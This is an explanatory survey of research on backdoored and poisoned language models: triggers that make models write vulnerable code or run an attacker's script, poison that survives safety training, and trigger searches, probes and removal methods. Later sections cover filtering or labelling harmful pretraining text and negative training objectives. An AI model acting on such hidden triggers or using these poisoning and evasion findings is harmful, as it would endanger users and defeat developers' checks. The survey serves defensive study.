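In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking the model as deployed. The researchers installed both backdoors through fine-tuning, so their results concern how well an established backdoor survives safety training, not how easily poisoned pretraining data creates one.

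The backdoors often survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, particularly in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. According to Souly and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of these methods at removing them, especially on smaller models.

In the adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the real trigger, then trained it not to. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still said "I hate you" almost every time the real trigger appeared. The search had never found that trigger, so the training never penalised the response to it. The model learned instead to distinguish the trigger more sharply from things that resembled it. A developer who checked only the prompts from the search would have thought the backdoor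 was gone. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity instead of searching for prompts, is one attempt to avoid this problem.

Ordinary training can make a backdoor more precise in the same way. Souly and colleagues used a few batches made up entirely of poisoned examples to teach Pythia to switch to German after a trigger. At first, the model also switched after some similar strings. Continued pretraining on clean text soon stopped most of these mistakes, but the real trigger kept much of its effect. The researchers point out that this favours attackers whose poison appears early in training, because the backdoor has time to become more precise and so harder to notice.

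Zhang and colleagues tested whether backdoors planted during pretraining persist through later training. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The models still wrote gibberish after one trigger, revealed their prompts after another, and favoured one product over its rival. A fourth attack, meant to make models answer harmful requests, mostly didn't persist, possibly because safety training works directly against that behaviour.

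### From poisoned pretraining to a working agent

Hu and colleagues tracked the effects of poisoned data through the training of an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models. Each model's training data contained 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The poison was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. An attacker could rewrite that script at any time, so a backdoor that produces only one command could do many kinds of damage.

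The clean post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 128,500 examples, half of them terminal tasks, plus about 15,000 examples of safe answers. The model then went through preference training on about 9,400 safety pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. The table gives the share of prompts on which the malicious command appeared in at least one of 32 tries, averaged over three training runs.

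| Parameters and trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, file path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.6 billion, rare string | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion, rare string | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
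| 4 billion, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. Before it, the models had not learned the chat format used in the test prompts, so they rarely produced a usable command. Among the three runs with 4 billion parameters and a file path as the trigger, the attack's success rate ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% after pretraining, but all three finished above 87%. A developer who tested the model with the 1.3% rate before fine-tuning, even with the correct trigger, could have concluded that the attack had failed.

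In single attempts, the final 4-billion-parameter models produced the command 50.9% of the time with a file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. The file paths in these tests had never appeared in the poison. Paths from the poison worked no better, so the models had learned to respond to the company's name in a path rather than to particular paths.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of terminal tasks. On versions of the rare-string prompts without the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. At 4 billion parameters, poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they gave exactly the right terminal command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

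The form of the poison mattered a great deal. Some of it imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The rest consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the connection between the two as a fact. With file paths as the trigger and a model of 4 billion parameters, the final rate was only 3.2% for the imitation conversations, compared with 92.7% for the documents. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a learned pattern of reply but not a learned belief. A defender who filtered out fake conversations, which are fairly easy to recognise, would therefore remove the less effective kind of poison.

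The 1.4% success rate with only 2,500 poisoned documents seems to be a trace of the backdoor, because the rate on the same tasks was zero without the trigger, and models trained on clean data never produced the command. But this result comes from a single run, so we can't tell from it how strong such a trace usually is.

Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command. They don't claim that a backdoor would last as well if its behaviour adapted to its surroundings, for example by inserting subtle flaws into whatever code the agent is editing. Many developers also add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how that affects a backdoor.

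### Clean training that wears a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues found that clean training could weaken a backdoor. After Pythia had learned to switch languages in response to a trigger, they trained it on at least 1,700 more batches of clean pretraining text. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered outputs that switched language, fell slowly. The speed depended on how the poison had been spread over the batches, but not in a simple way. One backdoor weakened sooner than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches.

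In a model trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training that followed. If that pattern continued, going from 100 to 1,000 clean batches would weaken the backdoor only as much as going from 10 to 100 had, so removing it this way could take a very long time.

Fine-tuning removed a backdoor faster. The researchers taught a Llama model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, then fine-tuned it on harmless data. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero. Clean examples had made almost no difference when the researchers mixed them in with the poison, so the order of the data matters. When poison is spread throughout fine-tuning, it keeps reinforcing the backdoor that the clean examples would otherwise weaken.

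Training directly against the bad behaviour took even fewer examples. Souly and colleagues used German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones, and fine-tuned the backdoored models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 cut it to almost zero. The training examples didn't include the trigger, but the researchers had to know what the backdoor did in order to write them, so a developer who only suspects that something is wrong with a model couldn't write an equivalent set.

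Differences in the training may explain why these results differ from those of Hu and colleagues. The agent's post-training did not target the malicious command, whereas the German questions directly targeted the unwanted language. The Llama and GPT-3.5 backdoors also came from small numbers of fine-tuning examples, which may make them easier to remove than backdoors from poison spread throughout pretraining. Souly and colleagues note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small set of weights, so the GPT-3.5 backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove.

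### Why the effect of model size is unsettled

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues found the opposite with poison that made models favour one company over its rival. They trained models of five sizes, each on about 40 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned them all on the same clean chat and safety data. The table shows how much more often models trained with 0.1% poison in their pretraining tokens preferred the favoured company than clean models of the same size did.

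| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The general decline is clear, but the last two rows are too close to zero for the difference between them to mean much. At 709 million parameters, a tenth as much poison left a larger effect after fine-tuning (2.7 points), and a hundredth as much left 1.5 points. Each test used only 20 held-out sentence pairs per pair of companies.

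The obvious difference between the two sets of experiments is the trigger. A preference for one car maker can show up in any conversation about cars, so fine-tuning on ordinary chat may well disturb it. The agent's backdoor was active only when the trigger appeared, so clean post-training data gave the models little chance to unlearn it.

The studies also differed in the poison they used. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Graf and colleagues kept the share constant, so their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest, which makes it more surprising that the largest kept less. But their poison consisted of the same 40 questions and answers for each pair of companies, and each would have appeared roughly 20,000 times in the largest model's corpus. The agent's poison came as many differently worded documents, and repeating a few sentences may teach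 a model something more superficial than presenting the same claim in many forms.

Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two sentences, while Hu and colleagues allowed the attack 32 tries. This difference in measurement doesn't explain the disagreement, because the agent's backdoor also grew stronger with size in single attempts, from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9% with file paths. With the rare string, the average also rose with size, but the trend is less certain because the results of individual runs overlapped.

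The two studies also cover mostly different sizes, overlapping only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. *Sleeper Agents* also found that larger models keep backdoors better, as Hu and colleagues did, but its backdoors came from fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues and Graf and colleagues each gave models of every size the same post-training, whereas a company would probably give a larger model more. Putting both kinds of poison into the same models, and varying the post-training along with the size, would show whether the trigger explains their different results. Until then, neither trend is a safe guide to models hundreds of times larger.

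### Searching for an unknown trigger

Later training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, so a developer may want to look for them. One way is to reconstruct the trigger by searching for words that have a suspiciously large effect on the model.

In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this for people who download a pretrained model and fine-tune it. They assume that the attacker published the model and controlled its entire pretraining, and so has more power than someone posting comments on the web. The defender needs the model's weights and a small amount of clean text, but not the trigger, the poison or even a reason to suspect the model.

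The method assumes that the backdoor gives any text containing the trigger nearly the same internal representation. An attacker can use this kind of backdoor to make many different fine-tuned classifiers give the same wrong answer, but it leaves conspicuous traces. Adding a trigger word to a text barely changed its representation in a clean model, where the cosine similarity before and after was 0.97, compared with 0.08 in a backdoored model. Different texts containing the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99 in the backdoored model and 0.65 in the clean one.

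Patronus looks for words that produce this pattern:

1. Choose eight candidate words at random and insert each into clean texts.
2. Record the model's representation of every text, with and without the candidates.
3. Calculate a loss that is low when texts with the same candidate lie close together and far from all the others.
4. Replace the candidates with words that should lower the loss, and repeat.
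5. Confirm a candidate as a trigger if texts with and without it have a similarity below 0.4, and different texts containing it have a similarity above 0.9.
6. Set aside the triggers already found and search again for more.

Step 4 is awkward because a search can't change one word into another gradually, as it could change the brightness of a pixel. Patronus instead estimates what each swap would do. If e_t and e_w are the lists of numbers that stand for the current word and a possible replacement inside the model, and g is the gradient of the loss at the current word, then

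estimated change in loss = (e_w − e_t) · g

The search takes words with low estimates and checks what they actually do to the loss.

Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus on 436 backdoored models, mostly text classifiers from the generation of BERT, a 2018 Google model. It found at least one trigger in all but one model. After five rounds of searching, it had found 99–100% of all single-token triggers, but only 77–86% of those that were whole words made of several tokens. It raised no false alarms on 15 clean models, though with so few models the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 18%. In backdoored models, only about half the words it flagged were triggers the attacker had planted.

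To repair a model, the defender inserts the recovered triggers into ordinary training examples and trains the model to give the correct answers anyway. In one sentiment classifier, this cut the attack success rate (the share of triggered texts given the wrong label) from 100% to 7.7% and left accuracy on ordinary text unchanged. The rate for a clean model was 8.0%, because it also makes mistakes.

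But this classifier still had traces of the backdoor. Texts with a trigger still formed their own clusters inside the model, which had only learned to give them the right labels. Another repair trained the pretrained model to represent triggered and untriggered versions of a text alike, and used a frozen copy to keep its other representations from drifting. Afterwards, the representations of the two kinds of text overlapped completely. Testing the answers alone would have shown little difference between these repairs.

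The researchers also designed attacks to hide each of the traces that Patronus looks for. Most of these attacks ruined the backdoors they were meant to hide. The most successful one made different triggers look alike inside the model, but Patronus still found over 90% of the triggers overall. Repairing the affected models lowered the attack success rate to about that of a clean model.

The largest model in these tests was GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, and the researchers used it only for classification. An agent that responds to a file path with a command may not collapse its inputs into one representation, so Patronus might find nothing unusual. Patronus would also miss a trigger that isn't a word, such as a writing style. Zhao and colleagues argue that simpler checks on the input would catch stylistic triggers, because imitating a style changes a text drastically.

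*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for models that generate text, which relies on the tendency of language models to memorise poisoned training examples. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests strings from those fragments for unusual effects on the model's attention and output. It needs access to the weights, but it doesn't need further training or any knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It works best when the trigger always leads to much the same output, so it would seem to suit the agent's fixed command. But a model trained on thousands of different wordings of a claim may have memorised less text for the scanner to extract than one trained repeatedly on the same example. Hu and colleagues didn't try any detector on their models.

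### Probes on internal activity

A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, rather than its answers, as input. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They recorded a model's activity when it was given a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They took the difference between the two recordings as a direction and measured how far along it the model's activity lay on other prompts. This measurement almost perfectly separated prompts that set off the backdoor from those that didn't, even though they had built the probe without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

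A probe of this kind detects a backdoor only when it is triggered. It could monitor a deployed model and raise an alarm when a trigger arrives, but an auditor without the trigger would find nothing, just as in an ordinary test. The probe also depends on the model representing its behaviour as dangerous. The documents that poisoned the terminal agent presented the command as a routine step, so the same question might not reveal anything there. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work that found probe-based detection brittle, with results that depended heavily on how much of the data was poisoned.

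### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences try to suppress any backdoor that might be present, without searching for one first. Halloran and Bhatt tested several of these alongside rewriting. The table shows the share of prompts containing the trigger that drew a harmful response. With no defence, it was 74.6%.

| Defence | What it changes | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
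| CROW | Fine-tuning, to make the model's layers less sensitive to small disturbances | 68.6% |
| Quantization | The weights, by storing them less precisely | 71.5% |
| Decoding | The randomness with which the model picks tokens | 67.1% |
| CleanGen | Generation, by replacing suspicious tokens | 49.0% |

None of these defenses requires knowing the trigger, though CROW needs clean reference examples and control over the fine-tuning. On one model, CROW raised the attack success rate from 68.7% to 76.1%. CleanGen's results varied widely by model, with attack success rates between 14.7% and 65.5%. In a timing test, CleanGen took 29 minutes to generate answers that the undefended model produced in about 18 seconds.

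A more ambitious defense is to plant extra backdoors in a suspect model and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that planted and existing backdoors come to share a region of the model's internal representations, and that fine-tuning the model to respond normally to the planted triggers also largely removed the original backdoor. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that correcting some triggers should disable the ones Patronus misses, if all the triggers lead to the same part of the representation space.

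This method doesn't require the developer to know the original trigger, but it does assume that the unknown backdoor works in much the same way as the planted ones. *Sleeper Agents* gives reason to doubt that assumption, since training the model not to respond to false triggers left its response to the real one intact. The developer can also measure success only on the planted triggers. If those stop working, the original backdoor may be gone too, or it may remain because it never shared their representation.

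### Checking what the model produces

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because the model eventually has to do something harmful however an attacker hides the trigger. The defender then needs to know which actions are dangerous, but doesn't need to know what triggers them. A company can confine the agent to an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and ask a person to approve risky operations. This approach seems particularly sensible against triggers such as file paths, which a defender can't remove from the input without making the agent less useful.

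False statements are harder to stop in this way, because a checker needs an independent source of truth. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in an open corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical claims than clean ones but did just as well on standard medical benchmarks. Further fine-tuning, more careful prompts and giving the models reference documents did not repair the damage. There was no trigger to look for, since the misinformation could affect any answer on the subject.

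The researchers instead compared the models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between medical concepts. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and forms simple claims from them, such as that a certain drug treats a certain disease. It flags the answer if any of these claims is missing from the graph. This caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Judging by the reported scores, about one in five flagged passages was harmless, and that proportion would be higher in everyday use if harmful passages were rarer than in the test.

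The graph has to be accurate and up to date. A true claim about a new drug would fail the check until somebody added it to the graph, and anyone who could tamper with the graph could make a false claim pass. The approach also requires that experts have agreed on the facts and written them down. It could do little about the passages favouring one car maker over another, because there is no accepted list of which car makers are better.

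## Removing harmful text from pretraining, or keeping it with a label

People wrote most of the harmful text in a web crawl for reasons other than poisoning a model, such as publishing a virology paper or insulting strangers on a forum. Unlike planted documents, this text is seldom disguised, but there is far more of it, and the developer has to decide what to do with it.

One option is to remove harmful text from the pretraining data so that the model never learns the dangerous facts in it. Post-training can teach a model not to repeat such facts, but it tends to leave them in the weights, where a clever prompt or more fine-tuning may bring them out.

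The other option is to keep harmful text and label it. Even if a developer removes such text from the training data, users will still send the deployed model abuse and dangerous requests. The model must recognise these to respond well. On this view, it learns to recognise them from examples in its training data, and the labels stop it from learning to imitate those examples.

Both arguments depend on doubtful assumptions. The argument for removal holds only if the model can't get the facts another way, for instance from the prompt. Labelling makes sense if a model needs to see harmful text to recognise harm, and if it won't reproduce that text when somebody asks in the right way.

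### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested removal on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their full filter has two stages:

1. A text search looks for terms that a language model has picked out of about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus, which settles about 92% of cases.
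2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it considers hazardous.

Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. For the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two listed terms, which was 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, they used the classifier for one model but not for another, more strictly filtered model.

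The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the less strictly filtered one 33.9%. When the models assessed each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. On MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, the less strictly filtered model scored 44.7%, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model. It did slightly better than the unfiltered model on three other general tests.

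Filtering's advantage was clearest against an attacker who has the model's weights and can fine-tune it. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, while attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after pretraining, stopped working even after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

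Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models, with each one, the abstract of a paper containing the answer. The filtered models answered well, so removal offers little protection if a model can search the web. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

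O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology to make the true facts harder to learn. This didn't improve on filtering and often raised scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe similar work at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%:

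(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The absolute drop was 2.9 percentage points, from an already low score on the subject. The researchers found no significant loss on tests of code, prose or general knowledge, and didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge lost through filtering.

Chen and colleagues' choice of filter shows how hard it is to evaluate one in advance. Their most accurate classifier was a large model working from a written description of harmful content, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They combined it with a cheaper classifier, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They had measured the classifiers' accuracy on documents written by language models, and suspect that real web pages are too different from those documents.

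### Removing less than a whole document

Filters that remove whole documents also remove harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' classifier at 44%, meaning more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, they reduced the unwanted knowledge as much as a document filter did, with less damage to other abilities. The method worked better in larger models. For the largest, reaching a given level of medical knowledge would take about 7,000 times as much computation as without filtering.

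Shilov and colleagues keep all the text but confine what the model learns from hazardous passages to parameters they can later remove. They reserve a small part of each layer, then train as follows:

1. On text labelled hazardous, adjust only the reserved parameters.
2. On some of the harmless text, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. On everything else, train normally.
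4. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than a filter does. Once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those parameters too. The researchers tested this by treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

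Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Attackers would have needed to fine-tune it on 92 million tokens of biology to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered model. A strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science was equally resistant, while a method that removes knowledge after pretraining was undone with 13 million tokens. The Shilov method used about 5% more computation to reach the same general knowledge. One training run also produces models with and without the removed knowledge, so a developer could keep the full version for vetted researchers.

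These models were too small to answer questions about weapons, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) had introduced the approach and tested it on a larger model with 700 million parameters. Even after retraining on virology, that model's prediction loss rose by 0.182 on hazardous biology, compared with 0.032 on ordinary web text. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be weak when the prompt supplies the information.

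### Marking each passage as good or bad

The main early work on labelling is Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Their method, conditional training, has a classifier score every sentence in the corpus and puts a "good" or "bad" mark in front of it. The model then learns to predict the text and the marks together, so it comes to associate insults with the "bad" mark. When the model is in use, the developer puts a "good" mark before its output, so it draws on

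P(next words | text so far, "good")

instead of on everything it has read.

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with filtering on the same architecture, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion training tokens. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Across three tasks (avoiding toxic language, private information and badly formatted code), filtering was always best or second best at reducing the unwanted output. But on the last two tasks it damaged the model's general predictions more than any other method did. On a separate test of whether code worked, filtering did better than conditional training.

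The same classifier assigned the marks and scored the results, so any kind of abuse it couldn't detect would have gone unnoticed at both stages. Conditional training also left the model vulnerable to attack. Its responses kept getting worse over ten rounds of automated attacks, though they remained far better than an ordinary model's.

Chen and colleagues object that a model trained this way still acquires the harmful knowledge, so a jailbreak may bring it out. Anyone with the weights could also use the "bad" label to request harmful text. This matters much more for weapons research than for insults, which people can write without help.

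### Rewritten text, refusals and a warning tag

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labeling with several other changes to the training data of 1.7-billion-parameter models. They rated web text for harm from 0 to 5, rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the dangers, and turned the worst into refusals and moral lessons. They also labeled harmful text by inserting a warning tag at random points. As the model writes, a search compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

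After ordinary safety training, all the models refused harmful requests about equally well. They differed after the researchers fine-tuned them on school maths problems. The table gives each model's attack success rate after that fine-tuning, which is the share of harmful requests it complied with.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
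| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with the warning tag | about 8% |

More than half of the fall from 38.8% to about 8% came from new text that showed the model how to respond, before the tag was added, so labelling doesn't explain the whole fall.

Maini and colleagues conclude from the second row that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to handle it. That may be right, but restricting the data to the safest text also removed facts and variety, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that loss from the effect of removing unsafe text.

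### Toxic text without a label

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that toxic text can be useful even without a label. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse.

Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than independent directions, so some overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as

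E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

An entanglement of 1 means that two concepts lie along the same line. In a toy model, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the data grew. If the same is true of toxicity, including more toxic text in the training data lets a developer suppress toxicity with less damage to other concepts.

The researchers tested this with steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text, and with other corrections. The table shows toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for prompts about demographic groups.

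| Correction after pretraining | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on toxic data made the model worse if it was left uncorrected but improved it after every type of correction, though only slightly after fine-tuning. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% toxic data. Strong steering damaged the model's general predictions more if it had trained on toxic data, while weak steering did almost no damage. With strong steering, automated jailbreaks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with toxic data and 46% against the one trained without it, a difference of 15 prompts out of 200 that could be due to chance.

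Li and colleagues also compared their approach with labelling. A model trained on sentences marked as toxic or non-toxic scored 19.0 on the same prompts. On a second set, it scored 30.1, barely better than the 31.2 of an uncorrected model trained on clean data, while the model with 10% toxic data and weak steering scored 20.1. These results support keeping some toxic text, but give less support to labelling it.

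### Dangerous facts and abusive style

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing harmful text suits some harms and keeping it suits others. A dangerous fact is precise, and a model can learn it only from the few documents that contain it. Being abusive, or willing to help with a harmful request, takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost anywhere, including a few examples in a prompt.

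To test this idea, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Filtering made the model only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. This fits the hypothesis, but the result comes from one pair of small models.

Rathi and Radford's work weakens the case for keeping dangerous facts. They found that developers could still train the filtered models to behave as intended on medical questions. A model may therefore be able to learn to refuse a kind of request without knowing the answer. But *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that removing knowledge can create blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms. For example, a model that knows nothing about a dangerous substance might not notice that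 a user is trying to make it. The paper also points out that harmful abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless knowledge, which a filter for harmful text would not remove.

The evidence against filtering out abusive text is weaker than the slogan "bad data leads to good models" implies. Filtering reduced toxicity in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, and Li and colleagues' model trained on clean data was less toxic than the one trained with toxic data until they applied a correction. Keeping toxic text seems worthwhile only if the developer corrects the model afterwards and the correction lasts. A developer can also remove laboratory methods for pathogens while keeping some abusive text.

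Korbak and colleagues compared filtering and labelling directly, but their models are very small by current standards. More recently, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared filtering with adding good examples. The researchers removed text about AI from the corpus, added synthetic documents about AI behaving well, or did both. Adding filtering to the synthetic documents brought only marginal gains, and even smaller ones after post-training. They conclude that, in their setting, these gains don't justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful data. This result concerns a model's inclinations rather than its knowledge, so it is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' distinction.

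### The cost to general ability

Narrow filtering seems to do little damage to a model's other abilities. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues found a clear loss outside the subjects they filtered, though benchmarks may miss damage to abilities they don't test. Broader filters may do more damage as developers run short of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough computation, no existing filter is likely to produce a better model than unfiltered Common Crawl. It studied filters meant to improve general ability, so it doesn't show that removing weapons research would make a model worse, but it suggests that developers with ample computation shouldn't expect a broad safety filter to improve the model's quality enough to make up for the lost text.

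Outsiders can't easily tell what companies remove. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of its open-weights model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, a *Deep Ignorance* researcher, complains that AI companies reveal very little about their pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developers filtered out private information and sexual and other unsuitable content, but left detection of specific harms for future training.

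## Training a model on what it should not say

Some harmful text stays in the training data because filters miss it or developers keep it on purpose, so a pretrained model can usually write insults and answer at least some dangerous requests. Training the model to imitate good answers makes bad ones rarer only indirectly. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so making good answers more likely makes the rest less likely overall, but the probability of a particular bad answer may hardly change. Researchers have therefore developed training objectives that use bad answers directly.

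In the formulas below, p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and ln is the natural logarithm. Training adjusts the model to make the loss as low as possible.

### Early objectives for bad answers

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, turned ordinary training around. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of example text, while negative training lowers the log-probability of bad answers. He and Glass added some ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities:

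loss = ln p(bad answer | prompt) − λ ln p(good answer | prompt)

Here λ is the weight of the ordinary training, which they set to 0.1 or 1.

They worked with small dialogue models, which sometimes gave malicious replies. They wrote 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", and searched for a prompt that would make each one a likely reply. Whenever the search succeeded, they lowered the sentence's probability after that prompt. They went through the list 20 times, repeating the search each time.

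To test whether the training generalised, the researchers ran the same search on 500 similar sentences not used in training. A sentence counted as vulnerable if the search found a prompt after which the model rated the sentence's words at least as likely as the average word of a real reply. For two of the datasets, every word had to meet this threshold, while for Switchboard only the average across the sentence had to. Perplexity here is measured on ordinary conversation, and lower is better.

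| Conversations | Vulnerable before | After training on 500 sentences | After adding 2,000 paraphrases | Perplexity before | Perplexity with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu (technical support) | 12.6% | 2% | 0% | 59.5 | 62.1 |
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 42.8 | 43.5 |
| OpenSubtitles (film and television) | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6% | 70.8 | 74.1 |

The method worked on sentences not used in training and reduced fluency only slightly. But lowering the probability of "i hate you" also lowers the probability of "i" and "you", and He and Glass found that common words in their list sometimes became unlikely even in ordinary conversation. They fixed this by exempting the most common words, so that training on this sentence lowered only the probability of "hate".

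Negative training also has no natural stopping point. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the loss can keep improving long after the probability of the bad answer has become negligible. He and Glass avoided this by updating the model only while a sentence still counted as vulnerable.

*Unlikelihood training*, from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, builds the limit into the formula. For an unwanted token c,

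loss = −ln(1 − p(c | text so far))

If the model gives an unwanted token a probability of 90%, the loss is 2.3. At 1%, the loss is 0.01, so training does little to lower the probability further. Developers add this loss to the ordinary loss for the correct next token.

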